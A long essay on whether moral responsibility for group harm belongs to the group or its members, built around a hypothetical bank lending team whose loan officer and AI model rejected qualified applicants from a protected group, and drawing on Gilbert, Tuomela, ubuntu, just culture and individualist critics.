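# Collective ethics and external moral criticism: can responsibility be spread across a group?

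## What it means to judge a group from inside and from outside

Collective responsibility is the responsibility of a group, as distinct from the people in it, for harm the group has done. Philosophers have argued about it for most of a century, usually with real events in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) lists Nazi crimes, the My Lai killings in Vietnam and a run of corporate scandals among them. Sceptics hold that only individual people can be guilty, and in 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous. Defenders reply that people blame companies, nations and sports clubs all the time, and that not all of this blame can be translated into blame for particular employees, citizens or players. Employers have recently begun to put AI systems on teams with people, so the argument now applies to a new kind of group.

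*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank lending team that pairs a loan officer with an AI model. An internal audit finds that the team has systematically rejected qualified applicants from a legally protected demographic group. The officer insists that she followed the workflow. The vendor argues that the model only recommended outcomes. The bank's compliance unit cannot find a single decisive act that caused the harm. The case was invented to introduce a set of experiments on how people assign blame, but it is plausible. The three replies could all be true, even though the applicants were still denied loans.

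### Where the judge stands and where the blame lands

"Who is responsible?" combines the question of whether the judge belongs to the group with the question of whether the judge holds the whole group responsible or only part of it. All four combinations of answers are common, so it is a mistake to assume that outsiders always single out a culprit while insiders always hold the whole group responsible.

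| | Blame falls on the whole group | Blame falls on a part of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge is outside** | A newspaper reader blames Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, for its climate of secrecy. | A member of the public blames Volkswagen's executives, more than its mechanics, for rigging diesel cars to pass emissions tests. |
| **The judge is inside** | The players of a football club say that the club let its supporters down. | The loan officer tells her manager that the model made the mistake. |

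A judge's position affects what she can see and what she stands to lose. The loan officer knows how the workflow runs on a busy afternoon, but she also has a motive to blame the model. A regulator has no such motive but knows much less about how the workflow runs. These differences don't settle where the blame belongs. In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, some participants imagined themselves on the team and others looked on from outside, but all of them answered on a slider that ran from one team member to the other, so nobody could blame the team as such.

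"Inside" and "outside" describe where a critic stands in relation to a group, not which school of thought the critic belongs to. A bank employee can believe that only the individuals on her team bear responsibility for what it does, while a philosopher who has never worked in a bank can hold that the bank itself is guilty. External moral criticism is moral judgement of a group from outside it. In its most familiar form, it names the part of the group that is to blame, but outside critics do this out of habit, not because their position requires it.

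Social theorists use similar terms differently. Heidegren (2013) distinguishes external from internal (or "immanent") critique by the standard the critic appeals to. In this sense, an outsider who holds the bank to its own published lending policy is an internal critic.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing a remedy

The word "responsible" covers several different relations, and the bank could get a different answer for each.

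Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Anything that helps bring about an outcome is causally responsible for it, even a faulty valve. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters for blame, requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without yet having the capacities that make blame appropriate. An adult who flips a switch can cause an explosion she had no reason to expect, which leaves open whether she deserves blame for it.

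Legal responsibility is whatever responsibility a legal system assigns to a person or body, and it does not always require fault. Anglo-American law sometimes makes parents liable for what their minor children do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* discusses this alongside a US Navy practice in which commanders have cancelled shore leave for a ship's whole enlisted crew because several sailors misbehaved. The philosopher Joel Feinberg classified such arrangements as group liability without fault, in which the whole group is penalised although most of its members did nothing wrong. So the model's output could be one cause of the rejections, and the bank could be legally liable for them, but neither fact would settle who deserves moral blame.

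Responsibility can also concern either the past or the future. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to praise or blame for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having the task of putting something right or preventing it, whether or not one is to blame. The political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that whoever caused a harm may not be the one who can now remedy it. At the bank, the person best placed to reopen the rejected applications might be a manager who joined last week. She can be given that task without being accused of anything, and she has some freedom in how she does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in this usage, an obligation specifies an act, while a forward-looking responsibility specifies a result and leaves the agent to judge how to reach it.

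The term "forward-looking accounts" can confuse readers because philosophers also use it for theories of what blame is for, a separate debate that does not bear on the manager who joined last week. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is only to ask whom to punish or reward in order to change future conduct, and J. J. C. Smart later defended a similar view. R. Jay Wallace objects that this leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a particular past wrong. Critics have also raised the more serious objection that a useful punishment might fall on someone innocent.

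The dispute about Schlick does help to separate being responsible from being held responsible, which a bank under investigation will be tempted to treat as the same thing. Whether someone is responsible depends on what she did. Holding her responsible is something other people do, for good or bad reasons, and it has its own consequences. If a bank fired the loan officer because a dismissal looks decisive, it would be holding her responsible, but the firing would not be evidence that she was.

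### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge before they blame anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Aristotle required that the act originate in the agent, without external compulsion, and that the agent be aware of what she is doing or bringing about. On the standard modern view, each condition is necessary for moral responsibility and the two together are sufficient.

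Philosophers usually take control to mean that the agent could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to perform some act, and will interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics doubt that the example rules out every alternative, and philosophers still debate revised versions. The bank case would be roughly analogous if the software would have blocked any loan the officer approved against the model's advice, but she never tried to approve one because she was content with the rejections. She could then truthfully say "I couldn't have changed it," but that would be a poor excuse.

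The knowledge that blame requires is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Before blaming John, one might want him to have been aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and that he could have left the button alone. Philosophers dispute the details of each. For example, some require John to believe that the act is wrong, while others require only that he be aware of what makes it wrong, which is that Mary will get hurt.

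The loan officer can take John's place in the example. She knew that she was rejecting applications, but she may well not have known that she was rejecting qualified people from one group more often than those from other groups, because the pattern doesn't show in any single file and appears only when someone adds the files up.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse, which is why the condition normally reads "knew, or should have known". If John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, his ignorance seems to be his own fault. But this reasoning leads to a regress, as Michael Zimmerman and others have argued. John is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for throwing away the booklet. They argue that he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If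 he didn't know, we have to look for an earlier culpable act, and on this reasoning a great many ordinary wrongdoers escape blame. Opponents take this as a sign that the standard of awareness is too strict. A babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though he wasn't thinking about the allergy at the time.

Nothing in the lending team's case suggests that anyone set out to discriminate, so any blame will probably have to rest on what people failed to check. Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for moral responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some count knowledge as part of control. The bank's case makes this view appealing, because an officer who can override the model but can't tell when she should has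 little control over the outcome.

### Guidance before the act

Blame comes after the event, but a team also needs guidance beforehand, such as a rule that somebody compares rejection rates across groups of applicants every month, or a habit of asking why the model scored an applicant so low. Collective ethics holds that a group's moral guidance lies in its shared norms, roles and habits, and so belongs to the whole group rather than to one part.

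People who hold that view can still disagree about who is to blame when a group's moral guidance fails. Someone could accept that the team's good conduct depended on the monthly comparison, not on any one person's virtue, and still blame the one manager who scrapped it to save time. Someone else could just as consistently think that moral guidance is a matter for each person's conscience and that the bank, as an organisation, should answer for what its people did. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about how groups guide themselves as evidence about who deserves blame.

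### Three meanings of "distributed"

People who say that responsibility is "distributed" across a group may mean that it divides into shares, that every member holds it in full, or that the group holds it and its members, as members, do not. At most one of these claims can be true of a given case.

The most familiar reading is that each member bears a share of the responsibility. On a slider of 100 points, assigning 60 to the officer leaves 40 for the model. Feinberg and Larry May both favour matching responsibility to contribution, so that the leaders of a looting mob bear more of it than people who hung about at the edges. But members can be responsible to different degrees without those degrees adding up to a fixed total, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that there is a finite amount of responsibility to hand out.

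Zimmerman goes further and holds nearly every participant fully responsible. In one of his examples, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle below. If each additional person reduced everyone's share of responsibility, a would-be killer could lessen his guilt by recruiting others, which seems absurd. Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher writing about his own country's guilt under the Nazis, spread responsibility in a similar way but on different grounds. He thought that human solidarity gives each person a part in the responsibility for wrongs done anywhere, and most of all for crimes that he witnesses or knows about. Critics object that guilt would then no longer depend on what a person can control.

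The remaining possibility is that the group itself is at fault, as an agent in its own right. Feinberg describes this as the group's "collective but nondistributive fault." In the philosophical literature, "non-distributive" responsibility, or more plainly "irreducible group responsibility," belongs to the whole group and does not pass down to its members. Peter French, who defends this kind of responsibility, warns that blaming a collective does not settle whether its members are to blame. They may deserve plenty of blame, but one has to show that separately. Many philosophers reserve "collective responsibility" for the group's own responsibility and use "shared responsibility" for what the members bear as individuals.

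Suppose the lending team had a second loan officer who signed off on the same rejections. If the officers and the model divide a fixed amount of responsibility, adding her reduces the first officer's share. If each participant is fully responsible, the first officer's responsibility stays the same. If only the team is responsible, we still don't know how much blame either woman deserves.

### What counts as a human-AI team

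Researchers roughly define a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work as they pursue a common goal, each with abilities the others lack. Those who want to distinguish a teammate from a tool tend to point to that mutual dependence, and note that people form teams on purpose and keep them going for more than one interaction.

Researchers use the term "human-AI team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed experiments published before April 2025. They excluded 111 of 252 papers because these used the term only for the performance of some system that included humans and AI, and gave no further information about the setup. The teams in the 53 papers that passed all their filters fell into five types, from an AI assistant to groups working on more or less equal terms. In one experiment, a person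 and an AI system checked faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over reliably from one type to another, and the same caution applies to moral conclusions. "Mixed group" is a broader term for any group whose working members include both humans and AI systems. Calling a system a working member describes what it does in the group and leaves open whether anyone could sensibly blame it.

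The lending team fits the broad definition, but its type depends on facts that the case leaves out. The vendor's defence is a claim about one of these facts. Hughes and Habli say that one kind of work team members do is advising, in which the adviser offers expert support but has no authority over the person who receives it. If the officer read each recommendation and sometimes went against it, the model was an adviser in that sense. If she had forty files to clear by lunch and approved whatever the screen suggested, the model was making most of the decisions, even though it had no more formal authority.

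## The case for collective ethics: morality carried by the whole group

A loan officer with forty files to clear before lunch will probably not check whether the lending model rejects one group of applicants more often than another. She might if everyone on her team checked, and if a colleague would say something when she didn't. Defenders of collective ethics use cases like this to argue that understanding why a group behaves well or badly requires looking at the whole group.

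### Plato's whole and parts

The case for collective ethics needs a distinction between virtues a group can have because some of its members have them and virtues that depend on the whole group. Plato drew it in book IV of the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. Socrates imagines a well-run city in which a few rulers govern, soldiers assist them, and a much larger class farms, makes things and trades. The city is wise because its rulers are wise, even though it has far more smiths than rulers. It is brave because its soldiers are brave, even if its cobblers are cowards. But moderation is an agreement between the weaker and the stronger about which of them should rule, so both must take part in it. Plato compares it to a harmony that runs through every note of the scale.

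A bank can owe some virtues to a few employees, while others depend on people throughout the bank. Three good analysts can make it good at judging credit risk. But a rule that every rejection needs a reason only works if the officers write honest reasons and their managers read them.

But Plato offers less support for collective ethics than its defenders might want. He admires an agreement to be ruled, and he says that in a moderate city the wisdom of the few controls the desires of the many. A group could be moderate in this sense and still treat most of its members badly. He also thinks a city gets its qualities from its people, since he can't see where else they could come from. So the *Republic* supports the claim that some virtues need everyone's participation, but it doesn't show that a group has a moral character beyond that of its members.

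### How members bind one another

Plato's discussion of moderation doesn't explain how an agreement binds the people who make it. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2022), starts with two people, Marta and José, walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway without a word, Marta can demand an explanation and tell him off. A passer-by who saw this isn't obviously in a position to do either. If José announces he is going home, Marta may well feel he should have asked her first.

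Gilbert explains both reactions by what she calls a joint commitment. Two or more people create one when each openly shows that they are ready to be committed together with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. A brief exchange can be enough, as when Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's" in Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015). They then have to act "as a body", coordinating their actions so that they behave roughly as a single agent with that goal would. Gilbert doesn't think this creates a new centre of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* similarly explains that to say a group intends to go for a walk is to say that its members intend to go for a walk together.

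People can also commit themselves in advance to accept someone else's decisions. In one of Gilbert's examples, Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he says "Okay!". If workplace rules bind in Gilbert's sense at all, they probably bind in this way. Employees accept that a manager may set the rules, and then owe it to one another to follow rules they never discussed.

People who make a joint commitment normally have to cancel it together, because they made it together, whereas someone who decides on her own to have lunch at a particular café can change her mind on her own. The exception is when they agree otherwise at the start. Patty, for example, who runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks along with him for as long as it suits them both, can stop whenever she likes. Joint commitment also explains why Marta can rebuke José. She helped to settle what both of them ought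 to do, so when she tells him to keep walking, she is demanding something that he owes her. Gilbert separates having the standing to make a demand from being justified in making it. Marta may have the standing to snap at José, but perhaps she should first ask him if anything is wrong.

Suppose the lending team had agreed to the monthly comparison of rejection rates. On Gilbert's account, a manager who quietly dropped the comparison would be breaking a commitment to his colleagues, and any of them, however junior, could call him to order. The agreement would also give the tired loan officer a reason to do her part. Gilbert allows that people's private goals can conflict with their shared goal. Marta, for example, may secretly be planning to start a quarrel halfway so that they both turn back. The shared goal still gives each of them a reason to act that personal inclination alone can't outweigh.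 A large part of the appeal of collective ethics is that a team can behave well before all its members have good private motives.

### Reasoning as "we"

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela based his account of groups on how their members think. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) describe people who ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Tuomela calls this reasoning in the "we-mode", while someone who thinks and acts as a private person is in the "I-mode".

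Someone in the we-mode acts for a group reason. If a club plans to paint its clubhouse, that plan is a reason for a member to help, whether or not he privately cares about the paint. He also shares the other members' fate, which Preyer and Peter describe as "necessarily being in the same boat". Finally, he takes part in a collective commitment. Tuomela writes in *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* that a member normally needs the group's permission to give it up. Tuomela adds that such a group can usually keep its status while its members change, so a good habit can outlast the people who started it.

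Critics doubt that this differs from an individual who happens to care about her team. *Joint actions we mode and I mode* argues that Tuomela never satisfactorily separates the two, and that we should therefore prefer an explanation in terms of individuals. A small example suggests that they do differ. Suppose two loan officers can each check their files for bias by an old method or a new one. If both use the new method, they catch ten unfair rejections a month. If both use the old one, they catch six, and if they choose differently, they catch none.

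An officer who wants only what is best for the team, but asks what *she* should do, has to guess what her colleague will do. If she expects him to use the old method, she should use it too, because catching six is better than catching none. He can reason the same way about her, so they may stay with the old method for years. If each of them asks what *we* should do, they compare combinations of choices. They catch the most when both use the new method, so each of them uses it. The economist Michael Bacharach developed a theory of this "team reasoning", which Hakli and colleagues relate to the we-mode.

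An individualist can answer that two sensible colleagues would talk to each other. They probably would, and an ordinary agreement would then solve the problem, so I-mode reasoning may be enough in most offices. But the case for collective ethics depends little on whether the individualist is right. Even if a team's norms consist only of individual attitudes, the norms can't guide anyone until those attitudes are widely held and people know that others hold them.

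### When the community comes first

In Gilbert's examples, people who are already complete persons bind themselves to each other, whereas some African philosophers start with the community. *Ubuntu*, a southern African word often translated as "humaneness", is linked to the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti wrote in 1984 that in the African view "it is the community which defines the person as person", rather than some fixed quality like rationality, will or memory. He thought that people acquire full personhood and that the community plays a crucial role in this. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals*, which quotes him, treats ubuntu as closely associated with African communalism but not identical to it.

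Menkiti makes a very broad claim by speaking for a whole continent. But if he is even partly right, everyone who judges their own group's morality does so with a moral judgment that the group helped form.

Thaddeus Metz, in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa* (2011), addresses three common complaints about ubuntu: that it is too vague, that it neglects individual freedom, and that it suits small traditional communities better than an industrial society. He constructs a moral theory with southern African roots that a judge could use, and leaves the work of reporting what traditional peoples believed to anthropologists. Anthony Oyowe replied in *Strange Bedfellows* that a theory which puts communal harmony first can't ground individual freedom and rights. Metz answered that Oyowe had misread the theory and had not yet engaged with how it derives that freedom and those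 rights.

Metz's theory bases human dignity on each person's capacity for community. This gives a dissenter some protection, because she keeps that capacity even when her neighbours are furious with her. The theory also differs somewhat from Menkiti's, since her dignity no longer depends on what the community has made of her. A communal ethics seems to need some such basis for dignity if it is to protect dissenters.

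### Blaming the person or examining the system

Hospitals and airlines have a more practical version of collective ethics. In *Human error*, an article in the *BMJ*, the British psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of responding to accidents. People who take the person approach blame an accident on a careless or forgetful nurse or pilot, and they retrain, shame or discipline that person. People who take the system approach assume that everyone makes mistakes and ask why the defences against those mistakes failed. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. One hole might open for a second, when a nurse picks up the wrong syringe. Another might have been there for years, because two drugs come in nearly identical packaging.

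Reason's advice concerns prevention and leaves open who deserves blame. Organisations that try to fit blame into the system approach call the result a "just culture". They don't punish honest mistakes, but they discipline staff who are reckless or cause harm on purpose. Since 1976, for example, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The reasoning is that people who expect punishment hide their errors, and then nobody learns from them. A just culture also expects junior staff to speak up when a senior colleague is about to make a mistake, which comes close to what Plato condemned as one class meddling in another's work.

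Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found evidence for this reasoning. She surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals and compared their answers with about six months of data on medication errors. She expected units with good leadership and good working relationships to have fewer errors, but they had more. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then observed the units and found that staff spoke more openly about mistakes where the recorded rates were high. Edmondson concluded that the good units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. The sample is very small, and the study doesn't show that openness made patients safer. But it suggests that a hospital that ranked its units by recorded errors could punish the units that were most open about their mistakes.

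Evidence on harm itself is mixed. Some comes from studies of surgical checklists, although these test a shared routine and not a just culture. With a checklist, the whole team stops at set points in an operation to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared outcomes before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist, with more than 3,700 patients in each period. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same kind of comparison for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

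Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes may have affected both results. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Another plausible explanation is that Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and teams may have ticked the boxes without committing to hold one another to the steps.

### A cohesive group with a bad morality

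Whatever helps a group hold its members to good norms also helps it hold them to bad ones. Gilbert accepts this. She says people can jointly commit to a morally suspect goal, and that each then has the standing to demand that the others pursue it, although they most likely shouldn't make or comply with such demands. She also claims that joint commitments create genuine obligations even when people made them under coercion or for an immoral end. A review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this perhaps her most startling claim.

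Suppose instead that the lending team's understanding is that nobody second-guesses the model, because doing so slows everyone down. A new officer starts running her own checks. Her colleagues tell her to stop, and on Gilbert's account they have the standing to do so. They may not notice anything wrong with the habit they are defending. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry May argues that membership of a group shapes people's attitudes before they reflect on them. He also holds that people whose attitudes help sustain a racist climate bear significant responsibility for racist violence, even if they took no part in it. A just culture does little to help here, because staff report what they recognise as mistakes, and the whole team considers this habit good practice.

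The American political theorist Michael Walzer offers a reply in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). He thinks the best critics are usually "connected" ones, who belong to the group and argue from standards its members already profess. His model is the biblical prophet Amos, who condemned the rich of Israel for oppressing the poor while observing religious festivals. Amos could appeal to a covenant his listeners accepted. Walzer contrasts him with Jonah, who arrived in Nineveh as a stranger and could only tell the city that its wickedness would destroy it. Groups rarely live up to the principles they use to justify themselves, so a critic like Amos can nearly always find one that the group is breaking. The new loan officer might point to the bank's own published promise to treat all applicants equally.

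This reply works well when the group is hypocritical, but less well when members sincerely hold a bad morality and live up to it. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer had argued that a society is just when it lives by its members' shared understandings, and discussed a caste society as an example. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that this would make caste just wherever people accepted it. Walzer replied that such acceptance is seldom as complete as it looks. He also recognised a minimal moral code, common to nearly all societies, that forbids such things as murder and gross cruelty. But a critic who falls back on that code is no longer relying on anything distinctive to the group, and most unfair lending falls far short of gross cruelty.

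The rejected applicants can't rebuke the team as fellow members, because they don't belong to it, and they can't see the other files. An outsider may be useful here even if she shares all the bank's values. A regulator who reviews the files together can show the team the pattern, and Walzer's critic can then hold the bank to its promise. The insiders had a good standard but lacked the facts. Collective ethics can accept such help without giving up its main claim, but it can't easily claim that a group's own norms are always enough to correct the group.

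### Sharing a norm with an AI member

Several researchers have proposed extending shared ethics to human-AI teams. In *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2021) reviewed work on ethical AI and ethical teamwork and combined it into a model of what such a team needs. The model includes a well-behaved AI system, but also the process by which the team works ethically and the outside requirements it depends on, such as policy and regulation.

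Some of the same researchers later tested how people respond when an AI teammate breaks a moral norm (Schelble et al., 2022, *Towards Ethical AI*). Forty teams, each with two people and a teammate presented as autonomous, completed three simulated missions. In some teams the AI teammate acted unethically and then either apologised or denied wrongdoing. People on those teams trusted both the AI and the team as a whole less, and neither the apology nor the denial restored their trust. So people applied moral norms to the AI teammate, at least enough to notice a breach. An apology from a human colleague might have failed too, so the failed apology may not mean that people thought the AI couldn't renew a commitment.

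In *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, Keles (2025) goes further and attributes virtues and vices to the human-AI system as a whole. In an airliner's cockpit, for example, safety depends on the pilots' judgement, the autopilot's reliability and how well the two work together. Keles suggests that the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 could be described as a lack of practical wisdom in the human-machine team, even if neither the pilots nor the autopilot's designers were unwise. Similarly, a trading firm might be greedy because of the goal it has given its algorithm and the culture around it, whatever its individual traders are like.

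Keles grants that, on current understanding, AI systems can't feel compassion or intend honesty, and says that a medical system that puts patients before costs gets its moral orientation from people. This makes it hard to see what the word "virtue" adds. An autopilot that disengages at a bad moment has a fault, which engineers can describe without mentioning wisdom. The idea is more useful as practical advice. A bank that wanted its lending system as a whole to be just would have to test the model for bias and also train its officers to question the results. It might also have the model output a confidence level, as Keles recommends, so that officers know when to check a result more carefully.

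None of this yet makes the AI system a party to the norm. On Gilbert's account, a party must express readiness to be committed, normally can't withdraw alone, and can make demands of the others and owe them something. A language model can already produce the sentences a party would use. If the lending model displayed "We agreed to check cases like this one", the officer might well stop and check. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could mean what it said. The answer depends partly on whether it has moral grasp, the capacity to understand moral considerations and act on them.

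Even if it could, there would be a more practical obstacle, because the vendor can replace the model overnight and the new version may stop raising the cases that the old one raised. A human colleague can break a promise to her team, but no vendor can erase it from her mind. A lasting joint commitment with an AI member would therefore need the vendor's cooperation, or at least a rule that nobody changes the model without telling the team.

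The human members can still make commitments to one another about the model. They can agree to repeat the monthly comparison after every update and to answer each warning in writing before they reject an applicant. Jane and Tom's arrangement shows how people can bind themselves to decisions they haven't yet heard, and a team could treat the model's warnings in much the same way without supposing that the model had agreed to anything. An officer who ignored a warning would owe her colleagues an explanation, though she would owe the model nothing.

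## The case for holding particular members responsible

Individualists about responsibility hold that when a group does wrong, the blame belongs to particular people in it, each for what he or she did or failed to do. An officer who ignores the model's warning may owe her colleagues an explanation, but the applicants she rejected will want to know whether she is to blame, and individualists think this is the right kind of question.

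### Why only individuals could deserve blame

The main individualist argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody deserves moral blame without having made a faulty choice.
2. Only individual people make choices.
3. So only individual people deserve moral blame.

H. D. Lewis (1948), R. S. Downie (1969), Steven Sverdlik (1987) and Jan Narveson (2002) each defended part of this position in a paper titled *Collective Responsibility*.

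Lewis thought it one of the most certain principles in ethics that no one can be morally responsible for what somebody else does. He imagined a burglary carried out by a habitual thief and a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim tells them how to get in, someone else covers their escape, and a receiver disposes of the goods. Lewis wrote of this case, "It is not one crime that we have but many," so the five do not share responsibility for a single crime. Each person's guilt is proportionate to his own part, and the acquaintance may turn out to be the worst of them, even if the law never reaches him.

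Lewis treated social injustice in the same way. If a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, people may say that society is as guilty as she is. Lewis answered that "society" is an abstraction and can't be guilty. He thought other people may well be to blame for leaving her in need, though not for the theft, and each only in proportion to what they could have done to help.

David Cooper argued that a group can bear responsibility that does not reduce to the responsibility of its members. Downie, in reply, agreed that such responsibility exists but denied that it is moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that moral blame requires a morally faulty decision, and only individuals make those. Narveson argued that individuals are the basic bearers of responsibility "because that is all there are", and that it is rational to assign responsibility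 in proportion to what each contributed.

Defenders of group responsibility usually attack the premise that only individuals make choices, arguing that a company or a court can decide things for itself. Sverdlik doesn't defend the premise. He sets aside whether a corporation can be guilty in its own right and asks only how responsibility falls on the people in a group.

Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, disputes the other premise. She accepts that groups can't act or intend in the individualist's sense, but argues that blame requires this ability only on one conception of blame, which she traces to Kant. On that conception, blameworthiness is a fact about a person's will, lies wholly within that person's control, and doesn't depend on anyone's practice of blaming. Smiley doubts that even individuals have so much control. An individualist could require something more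 modest, such as an ordinary ability to understand and choose, but would then need a new reason to think that no organisation could meet the requirement.

### Fairness to innocent members

Individualists also object that collective blame is unfair to people who did nothing wrong. This objection would matter even if groups could make choices. Lewis gives the example of a teacher who punishes a whole class because he can't find the offenders. Reparations after a war are harsher, since they burden children who were not yet born when it began. Lewis accepted that such measures are sometimes necessary, but denied that they make the innocent guilty.

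Erin Miller's *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (2021) gives a more detailed example. A car company is considering a cheaper ignition switch. Of the three engineers who review it, one insists it is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report. As policy also requires, the board defers to the executive who presents the report, and it approves the switch nine votes to one. The board later triples production. Doubts circulate among the staff but never reach the board, and six drivers die.

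In one version of the story, the engineer who thought the switch was unsafe keeps warning her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a blog post. The company demotes her for "disruptive behavior". Miller calls her Heroic. If the company is guilty and every employee inherits some of its guilt, Heroic inherits some too, which seems plainly unfair.

But nobody has to accept that guilt passes down in this way. Anyone who believes in irreducible group responsibility, which Kirk Ludwig discusses in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019), can condemn the car company and exonerate Heroic.

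Miller replies that a company can't feel moral pressure apart from its members, because somebody has to call the vote that changes the policy. Blaming the company either puts hardly any pressure on the members, and so won't move them to act, or puts real pressure on all of them, which is unfair to people like Heroic. This is a good reason to doubt that blaming companies does much good. It also shows that companies aren't guilty only if Miller is right that the effects of holding someone responsible can help determine who is responsible. Someone who rejects that claim can accept her dilemma and still think the car company guilty.

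### What an outside critic has to establish

A critic who wants to blame one member of a group has to show that this person contributed to the harm, met the usual conditions of control and knowledge, and has no good excuse. Contribution alone is not enough, as one of Sverdlik's examples shows. Terrorists blow up a railway bridge as a train crosses it. The passengers would have lived if the engineer hadn't been driving the train, but he had no reason to suspect anything and is entirely innocent.

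Sverdlik concludes that people are responsible for their own actions first, and for results only because their actions helped to produce them. An individualist can then say that several people are each responsible for a single outcome, as in Zimmerman's boulder case, because each of them acted to produce it.

He also says that it would be unfair to blame someone for a result he didn't intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this remark, which on its own makes him look stricter than he is. He also accepts that people can be to blame for harm they cause recklessly or negligently. Suppose a building firm fails to screen off a roof and a falling tile hits a passer-by. The manager could have foreseen the injury, and the worker who dropped the tile probably could have too. The manager's ten-year-old son, who had handed the worker the tile, could not have foreseen it, so he is not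 to blame even though he also contributed to the accident.

Lewis held that no one is morally guilty except for conduct "which he himself considered to be wrong." By that standard, a loan officer who saw nothing wrong with the rejections would be innocent, however careless she had been. Individualists do better to follow Sverdlik here, because Lewis's standard would also excuse a surgical team that left a sponge inside a patient, as long as nobody noticed it.

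The loan officer contributed, since she rejected the applications. How much control she had depends on whether she could override the model and had time to consider doing so. It is less clear what she should have known, because she could not have seen the pattern in any single file. The critic would need further evidence, such as repeated complaints that reached her or training in what to look for. "I followed the workflow" is a reasonable excuse if she had no cause to distrust the workflow, but a much worse one if she noticed something was wrong and kept quiet to meet her targets.

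Advice can contribute to a harm, as the acquaintance's did in the burglary, so the vendor can't deny contributing on the grounds that its model only recommended outcomes. It is more useful to ask whether anyone tested the model's recommendations across groups of applicants before the vendor sold it. The vendor might have a good excuse if the bank had promised that an officer would examine every file. Because the vendor is a company, a strict individualist can't stop at blaming it and must find the engineer who skipped the test or the manager who told her to.

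The compliance unit's staff may have contributed by failing to compare rejection rates, but this counts against them only if it was their job and they had access to the figures. Perhaps they asked for the data and the bank refused. Their finding that no single decisive act caused the harm doesn't clear them or anyone else, because several people can each be negligent even if none of their acts was decisive.

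Knowledge is usually the hardest of these things to prove from outside. Lewis thought that people can judge their own guilt fairly well but have little access to other people's moral struggles. Sverdlik allows critics to use membership as evidence. Belonging to the SS, for example, is good evidence that someone knew about the extermination of the Jews, although a particular member may not have known. A job title can also be evidence. Critics can reasonably presume that a head of compliance knew the rules on lending discrimination, and then let her show otherwise.

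### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave the standard statement of the main difficulty for individualists, the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson still defended individual blame, although others often cite the problem as a reason to give it up. He thought that both usual responses, blaming people according to their place in the hierarchy and blaming the collective, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted voluntarily, and then to examine her excuses.

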